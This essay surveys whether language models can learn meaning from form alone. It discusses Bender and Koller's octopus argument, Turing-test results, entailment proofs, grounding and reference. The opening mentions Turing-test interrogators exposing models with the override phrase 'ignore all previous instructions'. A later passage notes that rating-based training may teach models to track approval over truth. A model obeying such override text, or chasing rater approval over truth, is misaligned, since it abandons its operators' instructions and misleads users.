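The interrogators who did best said something strange or tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions". This shows that a more sensitive test would catch the models more often, as Bender and Koller predicted, but it doesn't show that their reason was right. A model that falls for the trick is caught because it successfully follows an instruction. Interrogators were also more often right when they picked a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something. A machine can therefore fail a Turing test by knowing too much, and Jones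 and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, not directly how intelligent it is.

GPT-4.5 and the version of Llama in the study had also gone through post-training, so unlike the octopus, they had learned from more than form. Bender and Koller exempt such systems from their argument and could therefore accept every number in the table and attribute the models' success to the extra training.

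GPT-3 as first released fits their definition better, but it faced an easier test. Its developers asked people to tell its news articles from real ones, and the readers were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Michael considers this test fair to the model but very weak, because readers couldn't ask the model anything and it never had to deal with anything new.

A proper test would put a purely pretrained model through long conversations about devices that nobody had described before. Even that test would be imperfect, because pretraining text now includes chatbot conversations and many discussions of bears, sticks and octopuses. The general prediction therefore remains open. But the paper's clearest example was arithmetic, where its prediction proved wrong almost at once, and the remaining failures of current models don't look much like GPT-2's.

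### Could the octopus memorise its replies?

Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not keep A happy by storing a suitable reply to everything she might say. They reason that people constantly form new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

A conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways. Ned Block based a thought experiment on this fact in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores a table with a sensible reply for every course that a conversation of, say, an hour could take. All it does is look up replies in the table. The machine would pass a one-hour Turing test, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. People often present his machine as a knockdown objection to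 the test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*.

Nobody could build the table. Suppose the judge types 100 words, and only ten words could sensibly come next at each point. The judge's side of the conversation can then go 10^100 different ways, and the table needs an entry for each, but the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out the limit properly from how much information space and time can store and transmit. Shieber's blog post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reports that a memorising machine could pass a test lasting no more than a few seconds.

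Llama 3.1 405B therefore can't have kept up five-minute conversations by looking up whole replies. It must generalise from its training text in some way. This counts against the strongest form of the copying claim, but it doesn't establish that the model has learned meaning, because a system might generalise over patterns of form. Bender and Koller's objection leaves out this possibility. They show that the octopus can't store every reply, but it doesn't follow that it needs *M* or *C* to produce good ones. Block's point still holds for real models. To find out how they generalise, researchers have to look at the processing as well as the conversation.

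### What could the octopus learn underwater?

Michael extends the story to test the conclusion about meaning. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word belongs on three scales, from light to dark, from warm to cool, and from saturated to washed out. It has never seen a colour and doesn't know what "light", "warm" or "saturated" refers to. It then follows the cable to the surface and asks A to show it an example of each end of each scale. Once A has done so, the octopus can apply "lavender" correctly, even though A never pointed to anything lavender.

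On Michael's view, the octopus must have learned what "lavender" means partly underwater and partly on land. If so, form alone supplies a good deal of what a learner needs, but not the whole meaning. Bender partly agreed in the conference chat, writing that once a learner has a "toe hold" somewhere, it can in principle combine that with the structure of language to get a long way.

Bender and Koller could reply with a distinction from their paper, which grants that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning" but calls this an incomplete reflection of meaning and not meaning itself. On that view, the octopus had only a useful set of relations between words until A showed it some colours. Part of the disagreement is then about what to call those relations. The rest is about how few examples linking words to things a learner can get by with, and whether it needs any to hold a convincing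 conversation. If a handful would be enough, it's still true that language models can't learn meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, but we can infer little from that about what such models can do.

Guerzhoy goes further and doubts that the octopus needs to surface. He compares the octopus to astronomers, who predicted the movements of the planets long before they understood them. Countless theories fit any set of observations, and scientists choose among them partly by Occam's razor, which favors the simpler theory when all else is equal. Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why the octopus couldn't consider every possible theory of the world above the sea and settle on the simplest one that explains the messages.

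His own examples from the history of astronomy also show that a false theory can predict well. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre got good predictions by adding epicycles, small circles on top of the planets' main orbits. The simplest version of Copernicus's system, without epicycles, would have predicted worse than the best model of the time. A learner trained only to predict might likewise end up with a false theory of language that predicts well. If it has only text, it is also worse placed than the astronomers, who could at least see the planets their theories were about.

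Guerzhoy also concedes that the octopus can't influence what it observes, which could slow it down, but he notes that this is true only until it starts talking to A. Bender and Koller call it hopeless to reconstruct intents from form without some way to guess at them and test the guesses. The octopus can do both once it has cut the cable, because it can ask A what a coconut is for, guess what she wants and see whether its next message satisfies her. Their argument is about a learner that only listens, but in the second half of their story the octopus also talks.

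## Can meaning be learned from form alone?

People mostly write what they believe, and much of it is about the world, so their text carries some information about the world as well as about which words go together. Bender and Koller's argument holds only if this information is never enough to recover meaning, however much text there is. Two proofs and several experiments address whether this is true.

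### Learning which expressions are equal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, start from unit tests in program code, where a line such as `assert x == 3` gives away something about the value of `x`. The proof makes this source of information as generous as possible. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets a correct answer. Formally, for expressions *e* and *e′* in a context *κ* (the text before and after them), the answer is

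ℵ(*e*, *e′* | *κ*) = 1 if *e* and *e′* have the same value in *κ*, and 0 otherwise.

The learner is never given the values. It must assign each expression a label. A second program, which can't make queries, must then determine from two labels and a context whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. A learner that succeeds has recovered which expressions mean the same thing, but not what they mean.

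Emulation is always possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are an example, since "2+6" is 8 on its own and in front of "+4". The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the expression, and uses the position of the first match as the expression's label. For "2+2", the strings "0", "1", "2" and "3" don't match, but "4" does. The search for "3+1" stops at the same place, so the two sums get the same label. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself.

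Most languages aren't like this. In Python, `x` can be 2 in one program and 5 in another, and in English "it" refers to different things in different sentences. To show what can go wrong, the 2021 paper describes a family of tiny Python programs. Each contains a number *n*, which the learner can see, and a function `leq()` that checks whether *n* is less than a secret number *M*. The language has a version for every whole number *M*, and one in which *M* is infinite.

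Suppose the learner asks whether `leq()` equals `True` when *n* is 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the answer is yes each time. *M* could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001, in which case the answer is no for every larger *n*. Asking about larger numbers doesn't settle the question, because *M* could still be finite and larger than any number tried. No program can therefore emulate every language in the family after a finite number of questions, and in this sense emulation is uncomputable.

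Merrill and colleagues conclude that their result strengthens Bender and Koller's position. They don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, but they expect those to be harder, because the meaning of a word like "that" can also depend on things outside the text. But their standard is strict, since it allows no mistakes and sets no limit on *n*. They note that if *n* has a maximum, the learner can find *M* by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of one million.

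Grounding also seems unlikely to be what is missing here. Suppose a learner could run the programs and see their output. For each *n* it tried, it would find out whether `leq()` is true, which it had already learned from the questions. After any finite number of runs, it still couldn't rule out an *M* just beyond the largest number it had tried. Finite evidence can't settle a claim about infinitely many cases, whether the learner has eyes and hands or only text.

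The positive result also has a weakness, because no collection of text provides a truthful answer to every question. An appendix to the paper considers text by many authors with different beliefs. If the answers reveal only whether at least one author would call two statements equal, even unlimited answers may not be enough to determine whether the statements are equivalent. But unlike yes-or-no answers, real text also shows how often people write each thing.

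### What people don't bother to write

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Someone who has written the first sentence has little reason to add the second, because the reader already knows it. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers give as much relevant information as they can without saying too much. If people follow this principle, how rarely two sentences appear together is a clue to what they mean.

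Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that a speaker with beliefs *w* produces a text *z* with a probability proportional to

exp(*α* *I*(*z*; *w*) − *c*(*z*)).

Here *I* is the amount of information the text gives a listener about *w*, *c* is the cost of producing it (its length, for example), and *α* sets how much information counts relative to cost. The language model never has access to *w*. It sees only text from many speakers, whose beliefs differ. Even so, *x* entails *y* exactly when

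*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*#) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*#),

where # marks the end of a text. The left side compares how often people go on from *x* to *y* with how often they stop after *x*. The right side does the same for people who write *y* and then repeat it. Repeating a sentence adds no information at all, so the right side measures how often people make a completely redundant remark of that length. If *y* is just as redundant after *x*, then *x* must already have conveyed it.

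Suppose a corpus by such speakers gave the following counts, which are invented for illustration:

| Text | Count |
|---|---|
| I have two cats. (end) | 2,000 |
| I have two cats. I have a cat. | 2 |
| I have two cats. I have two cats. | 2 |
| I have a cat. (end) | 5,000 |
| I have a cat. I have a cat. | 5 |
| I have a cat. I have two cats. | 40 |

The calculation can test whether "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" without referring to cats or to numbers of cats. The left side is 2/2,000 and the right side is 5/5,000. Both are 0.001, so the entailment holds. In the other direction, the left side is 40/5,000, or 0.008, and the right side is 2/2,000, or 0.001. They differ because "I have two cats" adds information when it follows "I have a cat", so there is no entailment.

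The theorem requires perfect probabilities, but in practice they have to be estimated. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting sentences in a corpus would work for four-word sentences if the corpus had about 10 billion sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on. Ten-word sentences would need about ten million times as many. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the formula relies on immediate repetitions such as "I have a cat. I have a cat." These are so rare that training does little to correct a model's errors about them.

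The method worked to some extent in a simulation. The researchers invented a language with seven expressions and three possible situations, generated up to 10 million texts from ideal speakers, and trained a trigram model, which predicts each expression from the two before it. With this model, the formula separated entailed pairs from others better than chance, and better than it did with raw counts of whole texts. But like the bigram model, a trigram model only stitches sequences together. Its success shows that the text contains information about entailment and that someone with the formula can extract it, but not that the model uses that information. Probes have the same limitation, since they can detect information in a model, but testing whether the model uses it takes an intervention.

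### A test on real sentences

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the formula on real models, from GPT-2 to the largest version of Llama 2. They used four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailing or not. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a score,

log *p*(*xy*) − log *p*(*x*#) − log *p*(*yy*) + log *p*(*y*#),

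which should be about zero for entailment and higher otherwise. (A near-contradiction can also score zero, as a correction to the 2022 paper acknowledges.)

The score distinguished the two kinds of pair well above chance, though far from perfectly, and it worked better for models that were better at predicting text. Unexpectedly, high scores went with entailment, the reverse of what was predicted. This means that the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability of following than the theory allows. The predicted direction did hold for some narrower tests, such as pairs that depend on "and" and "or".

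To find out why, the researchers took six-sentence passages of human writing from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and an online question forum, and checked whether the first five sentences entailed the sixth. The first five did so in 0.24 percent of the Wikipedia passages and 1.88 percent of those from one news collection. The researchers estimated that writers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000. About 44 percent of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier statement, and 36 percent were summaries or conclusions. For instance, one restaurant reviewer describes in detail what was wrong with the oysters and then adds that they were disappointing.

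The researchers first considered that people repeat themselves in case a listener missed something, but a version of the test that allows for this still worked backwards. They think a better theory would also have to account for people's habit of explaining something and then stating the conclusion, but they offer only a first sketch of one.

So the assumption about speakers was wrong, but the probabilities still contained information about entailment. This may have a shallow explanation, because an entailed sentence often shares words with the sentence before it, and language models tend to repeat words from their context. Bender and Koller had cited research in which BERT did well on one of the same four collections by relying on overlapping words, then fell below chance on examples designed to defeat that strategy. The 2024 study compared its results with a baseline that uses only sentence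 length, which doesn't rule out word overlap as the explanation.

Even given a perfect test for entailment, Bender and Koller could reply that entailment is only a relation between sentences. Someone could know that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" without being able to pick out a cat. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen say that ideal models encode meaning in an "inferentialist" sense, in which a sentence's meaning lies in what follows from it. Whether encoding meaning in this sense is enough to answer Bender and Koller depends on which account of meaning is right.

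### Meaning as relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning depends on reference. Many meaningful terms have nothing to refer to. "Justice" doesn't pick out an object, and nothing could be a perpetual motion machine. San Francisco has no king, but people can still reason that he would live in the Presidio.

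Ordinary objects raise the same problem. If a country issued postage stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages, people would recognise them as stamps, even though most people imagine a stamp as a small piece of paper and had never thought of such stamps before. They would recognise them because they know that a stamp is something people buy and attach to a letter to have it delivered. According to conceptual role theory, which Piantadosi and Hill defend, the meaning of a concept lies mainly in such relations to other concepts. Reference is one part of a concept's role, and some concepts have no referent.

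If this is right, nobody can tell from a model's training data alone what it has learned about meaning. Researchers would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill expect text to be a good source for these relations, because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to a result in physics, where researchers reconstructed the geometry of a multidimensional system from measurements along one dimension. Such reconstruction works only under certain conditions, and nobody has shown that language meets them. But the comparison does show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from limited data.

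A second comparison is with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often places the parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions. The protein shapes in that data presumably reflected the missing ions. Text might likewise reflect things that a model never encounters.

Bender and Koller had already answered part of this argument. They accept that a network's representations capture how similar words are, but call similarity "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". They argue that the representations aren't conventional meanings, because they come without an interpretation, and aren't communicative intents, because they aren't enough for a task such as building a coconut catapult.

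The point about similarity is sound. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so they may have similar embeddings even though they have opposite meanings. However, Piantadosi and Hill's theory involves much more than similarity. It includes specific relations, such as entailment or the relation between a stamp and the letter it is attached to so that someone will deliver it.

A more serious difficulty is that the same relations between words can fit more than one set of meanings. Suppose a text states only that left is the opposite of right, and that two left turns have the same result as two right turns. Everything in it would still be true if the two words changed places. Adding that most people write with their right hand helps, but it only connects "right" to more words, and the whole text would be equally true of a mirror image of our world. Being shown a single thing on the left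 would settle which word means which side.

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, defends the relational view with a comparison by the linguist Witold Mańczak. People can define most words through other words but have to treat the meanings of a few as self-evident, just as mathematicians can prove most statements from others but have to accept a few as axioms. Borchmann concludes that it is misguided to demand more of a model than mastery of the relations in its text. But the comparison also supports the other side, because a learner with only text doesn't have those self-evident meanings, and the practical question is how many of them it needs.

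*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The same book describes the view of Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, that researchers should settle the question by studying models' representations rather than by relying on thought experiments alone.

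### Colours, directions and a few examples

Text records the world unevenly. People seldom write "four-legged dog", for example, because most dogs have four legs. A model that learned only from how often words occur together could therefore end up with a distorted picture of the world.

Colour is a convenient test because researchers have measured how people perceive it. In a coordinate system called CIELAB, the distance between two colours corresponds roughly to how different they look. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compared distances in CIELAB with those between the representations of colour words in models trained on text. If orange looks more like red than like blue, for example, the representation of "orange" should be nearer to that of "red". The match was significant under two methods of comparison, and it was better for warm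 colours than for cool ones. The models had never processed an image, so this structure must have come from the way people write about colour.

A model can't work out which colour is which from a match in structure alone. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether adding a few examples would be enough. They showed a model what "left" means in a small grid world written out as text, then checked whether it could apply "right" in a similar grid. They did the same with colours. The smaller of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested had difficulty, but the largest learned the words it was shown and also applied several it had not been shown.

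This is close to Michael's story of the octopus that learns "lavender" after seeing a few other colours. If a model has learned from text how directions are related, one example can fix the meanings of several direction words. Patel and Pavlick suggest that developers could therefore ground a text-trained model with relatively little data.

Bender and Koller could accept this, because the examples add the kind of link they say form lacks. They could also point out that the grid was itself text, so the model never dealt with a physical left or right. The experiment therefore doesn't show that form alone is enough, but it suggests that the part form can't supply may be small.

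Bender and Koller's evidence about learners comes from children. They cite an observation that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. They also cite a study in which toddlers learned words from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings are good evidence that children need interaction, but weaker evidence that form is insufficient, because German television supplies pictures as well as words, and the children still didn't learn. Language models also learn from far more text than children do, and in a very different way.

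Jha and colleagues (2025) tested whether separate models arrive at the same structure. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, they trained a system to convert one text model's embeddings into another's without any paired examples. The converted embeddings were very similar to the ones the second model would have produced for the same text, even when the two models differed in design and training data. The structure therefore isn't an accident of one network. It could still exist only in text, since all these models learned from human writing. Matching text to photos without any pairs would more directly answer Bender and Koller's thought experiment about the jumping dogs.

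### Translation without translated examples

Bender and Koller saw a possible counterexample in translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, such as English and French. An ordinary translation system trains on sentences paired with their translations, so each pair gives it two expressions with the same meaning.

A system learning to translate from unpaired text in two languages can begin with single words. If the two languages' embeddings have about the same shape, a program can rotate one set until it fits over the other. Words that end up close together are likely to be translations of each other. Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 2017 that aligned languages this way without any known translations. To learn whole sentences, the system translates an English sentence into rough French and back, and trains to recover the original.

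If such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, Bender and Koller could consistently maintain their suggestion that translation doesn't require understanding. A system could match "chat" with "cat" without connecting either word to an animal, just as the learner in the 2021 proof gave equal sums the same label without knowing their value. But their claim about meaning would then be less useful for predicting behaviour, because matching structures might also be enough for other tasks that seem to require understanding. The absence of meaning in their sense would no longer be a reason to expect a system to fail.

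*When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) compared methods on ten translation tasks. Systems that learned from unpaired text did badly when the languages were very different or when the two collections of text covered different subjects. In every experiment, a system trained on only 50,000 translated sentences did better. We would expect these results if learning from unpaired text depends on the two collections having a similar structure.

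Current chatbots translate well between many languages, but they don't provide a clean test because their pretraining text includes bilingual web pages, language textbooks and other text that pairs sentences with their translations. Post-training may add more examples. As with the unit tests in Java, it is unclear whether these translations count as form. Bender and Koller hold that data specifying how the meanings of two texts are related are more than form. If translations on the web do count as form, then text alone can teach a model to translate well. If they don't, a fair test would need a modern model trained on text without any translations.

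## Does a language model mean anything by what it writes?

A traveller with a phrasebook can ask about the station without knowing which word means "station". So a word can refer to something even when the person using it knows almost nothing about its meaning. If this is true of language models, their words could refer to things in the world even if training on text teaches them little about meaning. But the traveller wants to find the station, and a model may have no such purpose.

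### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine two ways the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to trace the sentence. In the other, it arrives in a text message from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but the ants haven't said anything.

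Everything Luke knows about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence in a very short article. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is false, so the name must get its referent in some other way. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends on the word's history. People used the name for Peano, others picked it up from them, and it eventually reached Luke through the article. This view is called externalism about reference because it holds that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head.

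Putnam extended the point to ordinary nouns. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have still said something false. Their "beech" refers to beeches because they rely on a community that includes people who know the difference. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they were talking about different liquids. This is awkward for theories that explain meaning entirely by the relations between words, since those relations would be the same on both planets.

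A model trained on Luke's article could produce the same false sentence about Peano. Neither the model nor Luke has any experience of Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the argument from form leaves out the fact that people have used the strings in the training text to refer to things. This history may determine what the model's words refer to, even if the model has no access to it.

As Mandelkern and Linzen point out, externalism doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who deny that a system can *learn* the relation between words and things from form. Externalism concerns whether the words *stand* in that relation. A model's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the model could never pick one out.

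The best objection is that a history of use isn't enough, because each new user must also intend to use the name for whoever other people use it for. Luke has this intention, at least implicitly, when he uses "Peano", but the ants intend nothing. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the hard question is whether models have such an intention, and they leave it open. They warn against requiring too much, because small children use names successfully without being able to explain what a speech community is. But one could hold that even an implicit intention requires consciousness or goals of one's own, and that models have neither.

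Mandelkern and Linzen end with the story of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and transmits his replies. If Izzy learned to converse, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. The story is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference. But Izzy is a human being with wishes, as his message "Get me out of here!" shows, so the story is weaker evidence about language models.

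### Could training connect a model to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask about a model's internal states as well as its words. These states are lists of numbers, or vectors. Could one of them be about coconuts in its own right, without a person to interpret it that way? Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding:

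| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about |
| Sensorimotor | A word and stored perceptions or movements, such as "football" and the movement of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words, such as "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what one of them has said |
| Epistemic | A word and the entries in a store of facts |

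They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds only connect representations to other representations. If "football" gets its meaning from a mental image of a football, something still has to make the image about footballs.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, most philosophical theories of representation combine two requirements. A state must carry information about a thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have a function, something it is supposed to do, because a representation can be mistaken and smoke can't. The state gets this function from its history. For example, evolution selected certain neurons in the brain because they respond to edges in what a person sees. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it has failed at its function and so misrepresents the scene.

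Language models can meet the information requirement indirectly, because their training text comes from people who deal with the world. Most people's connection to enriched uranium is similarly indirect, since they know of it only from what others have said or written.

The function is harder to find because next-token prediction sets a standard only for text. A prediction is right if it matches the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to post-training on human ratings. If raters prefer true answers, training strengthens internal states that help the model produce them, and success depends on how the world is. A model that then gives a false answer has failed at something training selected it to do. More tentatively, they suggest that worked examples in a prompt, or pretraining on records of board games, could also provide such a standard.

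In a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have states with content without understanding language or having a mind. They add that the content might not match any human concept. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least make the strong reading of the meaning claim false, because some of the model's processing would depend on what its internal states are about.

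Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that the model is connected to the world only through its raters. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so real flies determine which detectors survive. A language model's answers succeed or fail depending on what a person thinks of them, and of the two answers about ketchup, the preferred one was false. A model trained on such ratings may have states whose function is to track approval rather than truth. When raters are usually right, it is hard to tell whether training has selected for tracking approval or truth.

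The objection is weaker against reinforcement learning on checked answers, where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This training mostly covers formal subjects, so on this theory the case that a model has states about numbers might be stronger than the case that it has states about coconuts.

Cojocariu would reject both claims, because on Cojocariu's view an organism achieves grounding by encountering the world, as a cat does when it tracks a mouse. No test conducted in language could then distinguish a grounded system from one that had only mastered language very well. That protects the view from counterevidence, but it also means the view gives us no reason to expect a model to make mistakes.

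### What a speaker has to intend

Even if a model's words refer, the model may not mean anything by them. On Grice's analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to have an effect on a listener, and intend this to happen partly because the listener recognises that intention. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may intend the host to realise that the guest wants the window closed, and to close it partly for that reason. If the guest shivers involuntarily, the host may still close the window, but the shivering is only a sign that the guest is cold, as smoke is a sign of fire, and the guest doesn't mean anything by it.

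In the lecture slides *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2025) gives an example that shows how far a listener's interpretation goes beyond the words. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other answers "Yes". The first person takes this as a recommendation to bring the umbrella, and the second replies, "I didn't say that." The answer commits the second person to the claim that it is raining, but the advice is the first person's inference about what the second was trying to get across.

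Bender and colleagues denied in 2021 that a language model could have communicative intent, partly because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Even if, as Salvaggio argues, the data preserve only people's wording, working out what a writer wanted would still help a model predict the rest of the text. In a letter of complaint about a broken kettle, the next sentence depends on whether the customer wants a refund or an apology. Mandelkern and Linzen find it plausible that models increasingly learn to represent communicative intentions for this reason, and cite Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) for the idea.

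Representing an intention isn't the same as having it, though. A detective can work out that a suspect plans to leave the country without planning to leave too. A model that represents the customer's wish for a refund likewise doesn't want one. Andreas's idea therefore weakens the 2021 paper's reason for the intent claim without showing that the claim is false.

Post-training may bring a model closer to having an aim of its own, because it favours text that leads readers to rate it highly. A model could learn to represent the reader and choose words to suit them, or it could acquire habits that happen to please raters. Models do prepare some words in advance, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, but preparing a word is not the same as choosing it for its effect on a reader.

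### Photocopies and invented names

A text might also have meaning even if the system that produced it intended nothing. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) begins with a view it associates with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that language models are cultural technologies which pass on what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into a faulty copier and was copied by accident. The copy gets its meaning from the biographer, who did intend something. Lederman and Mahowald call such meaning derivative.

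New sentences can have derivative meaning too. Suppose a program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had written it before, but it is meaningful because the name comes from people who used it for Obama and the structure comes from a sentence that somebody meant.

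Lederman and Mahowald suggest that large language models, which do more than swap names, carry over intelligibility from their training text. Intelligibility takes more than grammar, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. Bigram models are sensitive only to neighbouring words, so Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the longer sentences these models produce mean anything as a whole. A bigram model's "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" would be closer to the ants' meaningless trail in the sand.

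This view is compatible with the intent claim but limits what follows from it. Readers who look for hints in a chatbot's answer may be looking for something that isn't there, but they aren't mistaken in taking "Shakespeare was born in 1564" to be about Shakespeare.

Names that a model invents are a problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training text. A harder case would be a model that draws a new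 picture with typed characters and names its parts, because those parts didn't exist until the model produced them. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do such things reliably and ask what would follow.

They consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the new name its reference:

- **Raters.** Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without any training on human ratings could do the task well enough too.
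- **Developers.** A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended every reading to stand for one. But a team might build the same model only to score how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if its output then meant nothing.
- **Users.** A random process could in principle generate the same prompt without intending anything by it.
- **Readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but a reader could make equally good sense of words that the wind had blown into the sand.

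The alternative is that GPT-4 itself intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, which goes back to philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Apples have no desires on this view, because gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and more accurately. But the hypothesis that GPT-4 meant Robespierre predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight, and is much simpler than an explanation in terms of its weights. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that language models have intentions. They don't think this makes models especially intelligent, because rabbits and spiders have intentions too.

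Their example doesn't fit Robespierre perfectly, because GPT-4 also credited Marion Starlight with a famous pamphlet supporting the third estate, the commoners of France. The best-known pamphlet of that kind was by Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. GPT-4 may have represented Robespierre from the start and got a detail wrong, or it may have combined facts about several revolutionaries without representing any one of them. Researchers could test this by repeatedly rerunning the conversation from the same point and asking who Marion Starlight was. If the answers varied, a fixed intention would be a poor explanation.

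Interpretationism is also open to doubt. Block imagined a machine that behaves just as if it had beliefs and intentions but looks up every reply in an enormous table. An interpretationist seems bound to say that it has them, which most people would find hard to accept. Anyone who agrees with Block that internal processing matters will want evidence from inside the model as well as from its behavior.

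Lederman and Mahowald also mention a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) to view models as role players, which suggests a more deflationary way to talk about a chatbot's intentions. An audience can say what Hamlet wants, and use this to predict what he will do, without thinking that the actor wants to kill anyone. In the same way, we can say that the character a chatbot plays wants to help, without attributing any wants to the network. The comparison is useful for describing conversations, but it doesn't settle the intent claim, because actors have their own intentions behind the role and the dispute is about whether a network has anything comparable.

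### How much does the reader supply?

If nobody means anything by a chatbot's text, readers must be mistaken when they feel that somebody is talking to them. People's tendency to credit a program with understanding it doesn't have is called the ELIZA effect, after the rule-based chatbot of the 1960s. ELIZA's rules are simple enough to inspect, so a user who feels understood by it must have supplied the understanding. In an interview for WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, Bender also blames design choices. She sees no reason for a chatbot to call itself "I", and thinks that making it seem like a person obscures what it can do.

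The ELIZA effect shows that readers can supply the understanding they find in a text, but not that they always do. In the octopus story, A describes her coconut catapult and gets the reply "Cool idea, great job!" She supplies all the understanding here, because that reply would suit almost any message. If the octopus had instead pointed out that her rope was too short for the throwing arm she described, its reply would have made sense only as an answer to her message.

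Researchers could measure how much of a reply's coherence comes from the reader by moving replies from one conversation to another and checking whether people still find them coherent. Praise would often still seem coherent, but detailed advice about a catapult would make no sense as a reply to a question about fishing, even to a generous reader. The more a reply depends on the details of the earlier conversation, the less of its coherence can come from the reader.

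Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, restate the reader claim in strong terms. They recommend replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output", and add that desirable and undesirable outputs don't differ fundamentally on the system's side, "but only for the people interpreting them". A model does produce both by sampling tokens, but experiments are needed to determine whether its internal activity differs between the two.

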